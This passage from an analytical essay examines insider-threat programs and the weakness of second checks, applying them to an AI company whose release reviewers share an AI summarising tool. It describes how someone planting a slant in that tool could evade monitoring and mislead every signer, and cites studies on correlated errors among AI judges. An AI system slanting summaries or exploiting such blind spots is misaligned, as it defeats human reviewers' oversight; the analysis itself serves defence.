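A central team combines these signals, because one alone rarely means much. An analyst who prints 400 pages on a Sunday may be preparing for a briefing on Monday. If the same analyst has also hidden a foreign trip and suddenly paid off a large debt, the team has a reason to look further. The team does a preliminary review and, if there may be a threat, refers the matter to counterintelligence or security staff, the agency's inspector general or law enforcement. It must document each case and resolve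 it promptly.

The 2012 standards were only a minimum. After consultations in 2017 and 2018, the National Insider Threat Task Force added a "maturity framework" of optional improvements. It decided against new compulsory standards, which it called "a one-size-fits-some solution". Many agencies were still working to meet the original standards at the time. The task force's web page, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF)*, is now an archived copy that the government no longer updates, but this doesn't show that the standards have lapsed.

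The policy covers unwitting harm too, but none of the records that the standards name would show what advice lay behind a decision.

### User behaviour analytics and colleagues' reports

User behaviour analytics automates part of the search for unusual activity. The software learns each person's baseline, such as how many files they open each day, when they log in and how much they print. It then scores new activity by how far it departs from that baseline. Someone who nearly always opens between 25 and 55 files a day would get a high score for opening 600. The software can also compare people with others in the same job, so that it doesn't flag every accountant who works late at the end of the financial year. If the combined score passes a threshold, an analyst receives an alert.

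Software that compares people's behaviour with their own baseline works best on people who suddenly change. It is weaker against someone who was already stealing when it learned their baseline, and it covers only what computers record. *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (Lang, 2022) cites research which found that 73% of people who took sensitive material from their employers did so without using technology. Most often they hid the material in a bag or in their clothes, and eleven people memorised it.

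Lang, who directs the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, thinks behaviour analytics is promising when its designers draw on psychology, but that products built from data alone are often biased and ineffective. He considers colleagues better than software at spotting trouble because they know how a person normally behaves. He bases this mainly on humans' long history of living together, rather than on measurements of how accurate colleagues and software are.

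According to Lang, colleagues also keep quiet out of loyalty, dislike of "snitching", worry that the person they report will lose their job, or fear of retaliation.

### Warning signs in hindsight

Bunn and Sagan cite a 2008 study of IT sabotage by Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. Before the attacks, 97% of the insiders had behaved in ways that worried a supervisor or coworker. In 92% of cases, the attack followed a negative event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion, a transfer or a dispute with the employer.

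The figures come from looking back at known saboteurs, so they measure how often a saboteur had caused concern. They don't show that managers could have predicted nearly all of these attacks. To predict an attack, a manager would need to know how often someone who causes concern becomes a saboteur. That depends on how many harmless employees also cause concern, which nobody can work out without a comparison group.

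Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, including 5 future saboteurs. If all 5 behave in a way that worries a colleague during the year, and so does one in ten of the other staff, about 1,000 people would show this warning sign and only about one in 200 of them would be a saboteur. Disputes and transfers are also common, and very few lead to sabotage.

Hindsight may also have inflated the 97%. After an attack, investigators interview coworkers, who search their memories for anything odd, but nobody does this for an employee who has done nothing wrong. Lang's claim that somebody had noticed warning signs in most insider incidents has the same weakness. But studies of completed attacks also leave out cases in which a manager noticed somebody's anger, dealt with it and prevented an attack, so they can't show how useful the signs are when people act on them early.

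These signs are a better reason to talk to an unhappy employee than to accuse one. Bunn and Sagan recommend effective complaints procedures and action against bullying bosses. Both are worthwhile even if the employee would never have done harm.

### False alarms when insiders are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if very few people are guilty. Suppose 5 of an organization's 10,000 staff are malicious insiders, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it would flag 4.5 malicious insiders and about 100 innocent people (1% of 9,995). About one in 23 flagged people would be a malicious insider.

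Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the last insider. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of innocent staff, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and nearly a third of the people flagged would be insiders. A detector that caught all 5 insiders but flagged 1% of innocent staff would leave the team with 100 innocent people to investigate.

A second signal also helps. If the team investigates only people whom two such detectors both flag, and the detectors make their mistakes independently, about 4 insiders and 1 innocent person would remain. This is a strong argument for having a central team.

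An employee going through a divorce may keep odd hours, fall into debt and quarrel with colleagues, which could trigger three alarms for one innocent reason. Yet the team can't ignore divorces. Camp and Williams examined ten historical spy cases for Sandia National Laboratories in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, and in two of them a divorce preceded the decision to spy.

The calculation also assumes that the software evaluates each person once. If it evaluated everyone monthly, it could raise 1,200 false alarms a year, and analysts might stop taking them seriously.

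### Ignored signals and an insider who watched the investigators

On 5 November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people and wounded 29 at Fort Hood in Texas. According to Bunn and Sagan, he had spent years defending suicide bombers and Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues and supervisors. An FBI-led counterterrorism team in San Diego also had his emails with a foreign terrorist, whom the press identified as Anwar al-Awlaki.

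Hasan's colleagues had several reasons not to act. Removing an officer was slow and difficult, the Army wanted to keep psychiatrists, and Hasan was about to move to another base anyway. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory.

The Army made this worse by keeping detailed files on officers only at their current base and destroying the files when an officer moved. The evaluations that followed Hasan from job to job consisted mainly of yes-or-no answers and an overall rating, and all of his were positive. The San Diego team wanted an investigation, but the Washington team, which had jurisdiction, checked only the evaluations and concluded that the emails were part of a research project. Each team thought the other was monitoring his later messages.

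A central team that combines records is meant to prevent this, but it can do so only if the records are accurate. In the Fort Hood case, officers avoided writing down what they knew, so the evaluations were misleading. Even honest records about the AI company's misled reviewer would be reassuring, because nobody had seen anything to report.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence specialist, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia during three periods between 1979 and 2001. To avoid detection, he searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, changed how he contacted his handlers when he felt at risk, and avoided jobs that would have required a polygraph test. Meanwhile, the FBI concentrated on a suspect at the CIA. The Justice Department's inspector general later made 21 recommendations for improving the FBI's internal security and its ability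 to detect spies among its own staff.

Unlike the reviewer, a person who planted a slant in the summarising tool has a reason to evade detection. If that person also maintains the tool, they may be able to see when the company is testing it and read staff complaints about it. Bunn and Sagan recommend especially close monitoring of people who know most about an organisation's safeguards. At the AI company, that would include anyone who can both change the tool and see how the company tests it.

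### Why a misled reviewer looks normal

An insider-threat program would be unlikely to flag the misled reviewer. The reviewer had no grievance and had not recently missed a promotion. They opened their usual files at the usual time and signed a form they were authorized to sign.

Comparing the reviewer with colleagues could make detection harder. Suppose a larger company has 40 reviewers, who approve 70% of models. After an update, their shared AI tool begins to understate failures in its summaries, and the approval rate rises to 78%. Because that rate is the baseline, a reviewer who approves 78% looks typical, while one who ignores the summaries and still approves 70% looks unusual. A reviewer who opens thousands of pages of original test results also produces much more unusual computer activity than one who reads only the summary.

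Malicious insiders are hard to find because there are so few of them. But a slanted AI tool may affect everyone who uses it, and software that looks for people who behave differently from their peers would then have no one to flag.

| What the program checks | An angry employee who steals files | The misled reviewer | Someone who planted a slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievances | Often has one | Has none | May have one |
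| Computer activity | Copies files they don't normally use | Opens the usual summary and form | Edits the tool, perhaps as part of their job |
| Colleagues' impressions | May seem hostile or secretive | Seems conscientious | May seem loyal and helpful |
| Comparison with peers | May stand out | Matches others who use the tool | May have few peers with the same access |

An ordinary insider-threat program is therefore more useful for finding whoever slanted the AI tool than for finding the people the tool misled. A company that logs changes to the tool can look for edits that nobody requested. But a maintainer may have legitimate reasons to edit the tool every week, and insiders often need no unusual access. In seven of the ten spy cases that Camp and Williams examined, the spy got information while doing their normal duties.

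### Ana Montes and the advice she gave

Ana Montes was an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency from 1985 to 2001. She became one of its leading experts on Cuba and spied for Cuba the whole time. Her case is a useful test because her job was to give advice, so her position was closer to the summarising tool's than to the reviewer's. If she slanted her assessments, she misled the honest officials who relied on them.

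The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) shows how little there was for monitoring to find. Montes believed the DIA could trace her computer use, so she searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her work. She memorised classified material and reconstructed it later rather than taking documents home. She received excellent appraisals, kept her clearance through regular reinvestigations and passed a polygraph. She spied because she opposed US policy in Latin America, and there was no sign of large payments like those Hanssen received.

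Behaviour analytics would also have had trouble with Montes. Cuba recruited her before she joined the DIA, so her normal behaviour there was that of a spy from the start. According to Lang, of more than 200 Americans convicted of espionage-related offences since the Second World War, only she appears to have joined the government already intending to do harm. A program might do better against someone who changes sides after joining.

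The Inspector General's review suggests that security training and warnings about monitoring may still have deterred her from downloading documents, which would have limited what she could pass to Cuba.

Montes also told investigators that she had tried not to say or write anything at work that she couldn't support with available intelligence. She may have been playing down her influence. But if her account was true, a colleague who checked every statement in her reports could have found them all correct and still missed a slant in the facts she chose to include.

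One colleague did suspect Montes of trying to influence opinion. On 24 February 1996, Cuban fighter jets shot down two aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. The day before, Montes had arranged a meeting between US officials and a think tank that had recently organised a visit to Cuba by retired American officers. Shortly after the attack, a think tank representative told the press that the US government shared the blame. The colleague thought Cuban intelligence had orchestrated these events, with Montes's help, to sway the American public.

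A DIA investigator interviewed Montes and other officials who knew about the meeting. The officials' accounts supported hers, and the investigator couldn't substantiate the allegation. The colleague was right to suspect Montes, but the review's published text doesn't establish that Cuba orchestrated the events. The investigator could check her account of the meeting, but that didn't settle why she had arranged it.

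Montes remained at the DIA for another five years. By 1998 investigators were looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, who they at first thought probably worked at the CIA. One important lead was the agent's travel to the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay, but the military routinely destroyed some of the travel records after six months. In autumn 2000, DIA counterintelligence staff told the FBI that Montes fitted the profile. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. A Defense Department official told the department's Office of Inspector General that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky."

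A senior official told The Washington Times (2003) that Montes had turned up uninvited at a meeting of several intelligence agencies, and that a DIA analyst had mentioned it to the FBI. Camp and Williams also list her among the spies who drew attention by seeking wider access. This is compatible with the official review, since she could have kept her computer searches within her own subject while trying to attend more meetings. In both accounts, she was caught because people noticed something odd or matched her to a profile.

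Official reviews say much less about whether Montes slanted her assessments. The government's damage assessment, completed in 2005, focused on the secrets she might have given away. None of the Inspector General's eleven findings concerns the accuracy of her analysis. Michelle Van Cleave, who led the damage assessment, was also describing what Montes revealed to Cuba when she told Congress in 2012 that Montes had compromised all the programs the US used to eavesdrop on senior Cuban officials, according to CubaBrief's *Ana Belen Montes was released from federal prison tonight*.

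The senior official who spoke to The Washington Times in 2003 said that the damage assessment was examining some of the hundreds of reports she had written, and that her contacts with White House staff could have allowed her to influence policy on Cuba. Most details of the harm she caused are classified, as the DIA's Scott Carmichael said in The Washington Times (2007), so the public record doesn't settle the question.

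Gertz (2006) reports in *Cuban Spy Damage* that, according to the classified assessment, Montes gave Cuba a feedback mechanism for disinformation. Presumably, Cuba could learn from her which false stories American analysts believed. Her loyal colleagues might then have written slanted assessments without her changing a word.

The government had more than 40 transcripts of interviews with Montes and many years of her reports, yet the public still can't tell whether her advice was slanted. Unlike the investigators, an AI company can rerun its tool on the same test results with one detail changed.

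### Looking for a shift across many decisions

Monitoring can detect influence more easily if it covers many decisions together. The company with 40 reviewers could compare approvals before and after the tool's update. Suppose the reviewers approved 350 of 500 models (70%) in the six months before the update and 390 of 500 (78%) in the six months after.

The company first needs to know how much the difference might vary by chance. The usual measure is the standard error, which here is the square root of (0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 500) + (0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 500), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 8-point rise is about 2.9 standard errors. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least that large in either direction would appear less than once in 200 such comparisons.

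Each reviewer made only 12 or 13 decisions in each period. For one person, the standard error is about 17 points, so the same 8-point rise, a single extra approval, is only about 0.5 standard errors and could easily be chance. One reviewer would need about 240 decisions in each period for an 8-point rise to reach two standard errors. At this pace, the periods before and after the update would each have to last nearly ten years.

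The calculation treats the 1,000 decisions as independent. If many of them concern slightly different versions of the same model, the company has less evidence than 1,000 independent decisions would provide. False alarms would also return if the company checked dozens of measures every week and investigated whichever had changed most.

Even a clear shift doesn't show that the reviewers' judgement has got worse. The models may have become safer, or the company may have changed its tests. The old version of the tool may also have exaggerated problems and led reviewers to hold back safe models, in which case the higher approval rate would be an improvement.

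The company could rule out some of these explanations by giving the update to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and comparing both halves over the same six months. The models and tests would then be similar for both halves. But with about 250 decisions from each half, an 8-point gap would be only about two standard errors, so the company might need to wait longer for a clear answer.

That comparison could show that the update had changed decisions, but not whether it had made them worse. To find that out, the company could have someone re-examine a sample of approvals using the original test results and count how many broke its rules. Where no rule settles the decision, the reviewer could give only a second opinion.

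A steady approval rate isn't proof of safety either. If the update led reviewers to approve 20 unsafe models and hold back 20 safe ones, the total would stay the same. The comparison would also miss a slant the tool had when the company bought it, because the company never used the tool without the slant. It would almost certainly miss tampering with a single model's summary, since one extra approval in 500 raises the rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

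## Whether two people using the same AI still make two judgements

Monitoring would probably not identify a reviewer misled by an AI tool, so the AI company depends on the second signer to catch the mistake. In the release review, the manager had little chance of noticing anything the reviewer had missed, because both read the same AI summary. Nuclear sites and hospitals have long experience of second checks that add less protection than people expect, and engineers have a simple formula for how much protection is lost when both people tend to make the same mistakes.

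### How extra guards can reduce security

US nuclear sites rushed to add guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan of Stanford University warned that this could make the sites less secure in three ways: a single fault could defeat several safeguards at once (common-mode failure), guards could leave the work to each other (shirking), and people could take more risks because they felt safer (overcompensation).

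Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains common-mode failure with Sagan's example of an aircraft. Extra engines make a total loss of power less likely but an engine fire more likely, and a single fire can destroy the aircraft. Similarly, an extra guard might help the attackers. India posted more security staff at Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's home in 1984 after she received death threats. According to Bunn and Sagan, the two guards who killed her that October were a long-serving bodyguard and a newly added one.

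Shirking means doing less because other people are there to do the work. Psychologists have similarly found that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. People also take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, so several guards might ignore a noise that any one of them would have investigated alone.

Overcompensation means taking more risks because the extra protection makes people feel safe, as a driver might go faster after fitting better brakes.

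All three could affect the release review. One bad summary can mislead both the reviewer and the manager. The manager might also skim the summary because the reviewer has already read it, and executives might set tighter deadlines because two people sign every release.

Matthew Bunn, who later wrote the guide to insider threats with Sagan, accepted that these effects were possible but doubted that they were always strong. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) showed how much Sagan's model of shirking depends on the assumption that each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by a fixed amount. In that model, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard, and it no longer fell to zero.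 He also tried a milder multiplier of 0.95.

The table applies these assumptions to forces of up to six guards. It shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds if each succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points per extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
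| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think a handful of guards is useless. He added that extra people can make each guard more effective. Guards who expect attackers to outgun them may run away, while a larger force might stay and fight. A small team may also have too few people to follow a two-person rule.

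No public data showed which curve was right. Bunn suggested collecting data from mock attacks, although guards who know about a test are less likely to shirk. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated Sagan's three effects. Common-mode failure made security decline as the force grew, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to common-mode failure. Ghaffarzadegan took the simulation's assumptions mainly from Sagan, so it can't show how strong the effects are at a real site.

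Shirking alone is therefore a weak argument against a second signature. Even under Sagan's assumption, adding a second guard raises the chance of success from 75% to 84%. But every figure in the table rests on the assumption that the guards fail independently, and a shared AI summary undermines that assumption.

In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) thought that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He distinguished failures that cause one another from failures that share an outside cause. If a manager signs because the reviewer wrongly signed, one failure causes the other. The company could prevent this by hiding the reviewer's decision until the manager has decided, but that would not help if the AI's summary misled them both.

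### Two managers under threat and four crews in a hurry

The Northern Bank robbery, in which thieves took two managers' families hostage, had an outside cause of this kind. Bunn and Sagan point out that no background check or monitoring can stop people from acting to protect their families. They also cite a study of major crimes that found such coercion often works.

The two-person rule made the robbery harder, because the thieves had to identify and coerce two people instead of one. Someone who tampers with a shared AI tool doesn't face this difficulty, because a single change to the tool reaches the reviewer, the manager and anyone else who reads its summaries.

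In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a B-52 bomber by mistake. The US Air Force was moving cruise missiles without warheads to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, in sets of six that hung under the bomber's wings. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff at Minot decided to send a different set from the one scheduled. They changed the movement plan but not the work documents that crews used every day, which still listed the original set. Nobody had removed the warheads from that set.

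A missile with a nuclear warhead looks the same from the outside as one without. Four groups were therefore supposed to check: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the bomber's crew chief and the flight crew. The storage crew did not check properly, and the other three groups did not follow the procedure. The bomber flew the warheads to Louisiana, where another crew followed the procedure and found them.

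Bad habits had developed at Minot over several years. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but crews had started connecting the tow vehicle during the check. Some crew members interviewed by investigators did not think "verify" meant they had to look inside. Minot had once marked the missiles with orange cones and several placards. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that by 2007 the only marker was a sheet of paper.

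If each of the four groups at Minot had a one-in-ten chance of missing the warheads, and their mistakes were independent, all four would miss them once in 10,000 times. But the groups worked from the same outdated information and in the same lax culture, so the real chance was much higher.

The crew at Barksdale had no reason to expect warheads either, but they found them because they examined the missiles. A second person who shares the first person's expectations can therefore still be useful if they look at the evidence directly. The AI company's manager would do this by reading the original test results.

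### Double-checks by nurses

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the original prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and saying, "That's five millilitres, isn't it?"

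*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021) measured how often each kind of double-check happens. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the doses given with the patients' medical records to find errors.

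The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

An audit of completed checks would have found more than 93% compliance. But where the hospital required double-checks, they were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher). Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

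The interval is wide, so primed checks may still have a modest benefit. The study also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well independent checking works.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses (95% confidence interval 5% to 46%), and the errors were potentially less serious. Nurses may check more carefully when they choose to, perhaps because something about the dose worries them. However, the researchers did not assign the checks at random, so nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful in general.

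*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, ten of which examined what affects whether nurses double-check as required. The obstacles included interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low. The review also cites earlier findings that double-checking can become automatic, that each nurse may leave responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. This partly supports Sagan's idea of shirking, although most of the evidence comes from what nurses said or did on particular wards, not from experiments.

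The AI company's manager is in a worse position than the second nurse in a primed check, who can see the syringe and the prescription. The manager has only the AI tool's account of the evidence and knows the reviewer's decision, and both could influence the manager's answer.

### How often two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability *p*. The correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0 if they make their mistakes independently and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is:

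*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term, *p*², is the chance that two independent reviewers both miss it. The second term is the extra risk from mistakes they have in common. It follows from the definition of correlation, because *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of an event that either happens or doesn't, and *r* is the proportion of that variance they share.

If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, the formula gives these results for 1,000 unsafe models:

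| Correlation | Both reviewers miss the fault | Only one misses it | Neither misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (1%) | 180 | 810 |
| 0.5 | 55 (5.5%) | 90 | 855 |
| 1 | 100 (10%) | 0 | 900 |

At a correlation of 1, the second signature adds nothing. The AI company is close to this for any failure that the summary buries.

The table also shows why agreement can be misleading. The reviewers disagree on 180 unsafe models when they are independent and on none when they are perfectly correlated. If a company's signatories rarely disagree, they might be two excellent reviewers or two people copying the same source, and the release forms would look the same in both cases.

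*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to AI systems that audit other AI systems. It also borrows a model from reliability engineering in which a shared component sometimes makes everyone fail together. The same arithmetic works for people who rely on the same tool. Suppose the tool hides a serious failure in 5% of its summaries, and everyone who reads only the summary then misses it. When the summary is sound, each reader still has a 5% chance of overlooking the failure.

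One reader would miss 9.75% of failures. A second reader would reduce that to 5.2%, and a third to just over 5%, but no number of readers could reduce it below 5%. If the second person instead read the original results, the pair would miss just under 1%, even if that person had a 10% chance of missing the failure. Adding one person who has seen the original evidence therefore helps more than adding any number of people who have seen only the summary.

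An AI tool can make each reviewer more accurate but also make it more likely that both miss the same fault. Suppose two reviewers working independently without AI each miss 10% of faults. With the tool, each misses only 4%, but their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that both miss a fault rises from 1% to about 2.1%. At that correlation, each reviewer would have to miss only about 2% of faults for the pair to do as well as before.

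That example assumes the reviewers were independent before they had the tool, but people and machines often fail on the same hard cases without any shared tool. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Over a million tests each, the versions failed together much more often than chance would predict. If the two reviewers already had a correlation of 0.2 because some test reports are hard to interpret, both would miss the same 2.8% of faults without the tool, so the tool would be an improvement.

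Even a small correlation between two reviewers' errors matters when mistakes are rare. Amoei and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a hospital where doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and an AI model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. Instead, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, although the correlation is only about 0.1. If two reviewers each missed 1% of faults, the same correlation would make them about 11 times as likely to miss a fault together as if their errors were independent.

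Independence between two people or systems is also difficult to measure. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI model if it and the doctors are wrong together more than 1.2 times as often as chance would predict, and testing more cases if the result is too uncertain. At the error rates in their example, an independent pair would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few companies review that many releases, so the AI company would have to rely mainly on what it knows about how its staff work.

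People can also influence the AI tool's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a further analysis of the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Among 58 sampled cases, the AI listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. If the manager tells the AI tool that the reviewer wants to approve a release and asks whether it agrees, the answer may mostly restate the reviewer's opinion.

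### Separate duties that share one tool

Separation of duties depends on different people producing records that somebody can compare. Suppose the AI company's testing team uses an AI tool to write up its results, the reviewer uses the same tool to decide on the release, and an internal auditor uses it to choose which past releases to examine. If the tool plays down failed intrusion tests, the write-up, the approval and the audit may all be slanted the same way, even though the three jobs are separate. The records would match, so nobody would have a reason to investigate.

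The auditor's reliance on the tool could do the most harm, because the tool selects which releases the auditor reviews. An auditor may still notice something odd in a slanted summary, but can't notice a problem in a release the tool never selects.

If three people each missed 10% of failures independently, all three would miss 1 failure in 1,000. If they all relied on the tool that hides 5% of failures, all three would miss about 50 in 1,000.

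Whoever configures a shared AI tool can influence the work of everyone who uses it. In a purchasing department, a buyer might ask the tool which supplier is best, a manager might ask whether the price is fair, and an auditor might ask which payments look unusual. An employee who configured the tool to favour one supplier could affect all three answers without having the authority to place an order, approve a payment or sign an audit report. Nick Leeson at Barings held two jobs that the bank should have separated, so a list of who did what would have revealed the problem. A similar list in the purchasing department would reveal the problem only if it included the people who can change the tool, some of whom may work for the tool's vendor.

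Professional rules on auditing mostly ask whether the auditor has a financial or personal connection to the people under audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this is not enough when the work involves AI. They would give an audit a grade from 0 to 3 on each of three points:

- who controls the auditor;
- how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit;
- whether anyone could have altered the evidence without leaving a trace.

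The lowest of the three grades becomes the grade for the whole audit. An outside auditor with no ties to the AI company would therefore still get a poor grade for checking summaries with the model that wrote them. Under this scheme, a person who repeats a check without the AI would be much more independent than if they relied on the company's tool, because they don't share the AI's technology.

Sharing an AI tool doesn't always remove the benefit of separate duties. The warehouse worker who counts the boxes will notice that a delivery is short, whatever the tool wrote about the supplier. The three people also ask the tool different questions, so an accidental slant in one answer may not affect the others. But someone who planted a slant deliberately could make sure it affected all three answers.

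### Whether models from different vendors help

The company could give the manager a summary from another vendor's model. If the two models made different mistakes, the manager would often see something the reviewer missed. Several recent studies suggest using a second model helps less than people might hope.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

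The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes with a standard formula from survey research, in which *n* is the number of models:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise this above about 2.6. The majority vote was correct for 72% of the pairs, whereas independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on about 9.1% of them. Independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers.

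Choosing two models from different developers instead of the same one lowered their average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 to 0.39. The most similar pair was a model from Anthropic and one from Google. Kohli estimates that panels of people were roughly twice as independent as the panel of models.

Other studies also find that models share many errors, but differ on how much a different developer helps. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, and changing the developer, the instructions or the random starting point did not eliminate the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product labels for online shops, estimated that 21 combinations of models and instructions were equivalent to about 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so adding a second developer helped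 more than giving the same model a second set of instructions. The panel also did better than any single member.

At a correlation of 0.39, if two models each miss 10% of failures, about 4.5% of failures would get past both. That is much lower than the 10% that would get past one model that repeats its own mistakes, but well above the 1% that would get past two independent models. The correlation comes from short classification tasks, and the models that Kohli tested are no longer the newest. It could be higher or lower for summaries of long test reports.

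The benefit also depends on where the slant came from. If someone tampered with one vendor's model, the other vendor's model would probably not share the slant, so comparing the two summaries could expose it. An accidental slant is more likely to affect both, because developers train their models on similar data in similar ways. If both models learned to reassure their users, their summaries would agree. The company could also create a shared slant itself by telling both models to keep bad news short.

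Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that unanimous advice looks the same whether the advisers are all right or all wrong. They cite experiments in which people often treated related pieces of evidence as independent. They also calculate that if 20 independent advisers were each right 90% of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong, but at least two advisers would dissent in about 61% of cases. A manager who finds that several AI models nearly always agree should therefore not be too reassured.

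Zietsman (2026) argues that using different models isn't enough, because reviewers also need something outside the work to check it against. He put one bug into each of five short programs and asked four AI reviewers from three model families to find it, five times each, without telling them what the programs were supposed to do. One program broke a medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the patient's main diagnosis. All four reviewers missed that bug every time. Another program swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude described the wrong figures as correct in all five attempts, while Gemini found the mistake every time.

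Automatic tests based on written specifications caught all five bugs. This was an easy test for the specifications, because their author already knew where the bugs were. With only five programs, the experiment also can't show how often reviewers miss real bugs. But it illustrates that a second model helps only if it applies a rule the first one missed. Gemini happened to apply the aviation rule, but none of the models applied the medical coding rule, so only the specification helped there.

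A rule set in advance about which failed tests stop a release serves as the specification for the release decision. Where no rule settles the decision, a second model's answer is only another opinion, possibly with the same slant as the first.

### An experiment in which AI made errors less alike

Sharing an AI tool can make people's mistakes less similar. He, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *Tool and tutor?*, a study of medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China. In the first of two experiments, 336 trainees with no experience of reading scans attended a lecture and a short workshop, then examined 30 chest scans and decided whether each showed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned trainees to have help from an AI tool in the workshop, while reading the scans, at both stages or at neither. The tool classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

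To see how well groups would do, the researchers combined the trainees' separate answers into three-person majority votes.

| AI help | Average individual accuracy | Accuracy of three-person votes | Expected accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| While reading scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

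Help while reading the scans raised the accuracy of the votes by 12 points, more than it raised individual accuracy, and brought the votes closer to the accuracy expected if people judged independently. Help only in the workshop made individuals more accurate but left their votes slightly further from that standard, perhaps because it taught everyone to look for the same features.

The researchers also counted how many other trainees in the same group of 84 made each mistake. The average fell from 47.1 without AI to 25.7 with AI help during the scans. Part of this drop is automatic, because people who make fewer mistakes have fewer to share. If mistakes had been spread evenly across the scans, the averages would have been about 27 without AI and 20 with it. The actual average was far above the expected one without AI but only a little above it with AI, so the trainees' errors did become less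 alike.

The most likely explanation is that the trainees already shared many misconceptions. Without help, most of them misjudged the same difficult scans. The tool corrected some of these common mistakes, and the trainees didn't simply copy it. Those who had help only while reading the scans went against the tool in about 23% of the cases it got right and 67% of the cases it got wrong. They could see both the scan and the tool's answer, the researchers had warned them that the tool made mistakes, and the best performers won a prize.

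This is good evidence that people who share an accurate tool can still make separate judgements, and that their group decisions can improve. However, trainees who had AI help only during the scans missed more cancers (about 29%, compared with 21% without AI), though they raised fewer false alarms. For the AI company, approving an unsafe model is the equivalent of missing a cancer. A tool could therefore make the company's reviewers more accurate overall while making this more dangerous mistake more common.

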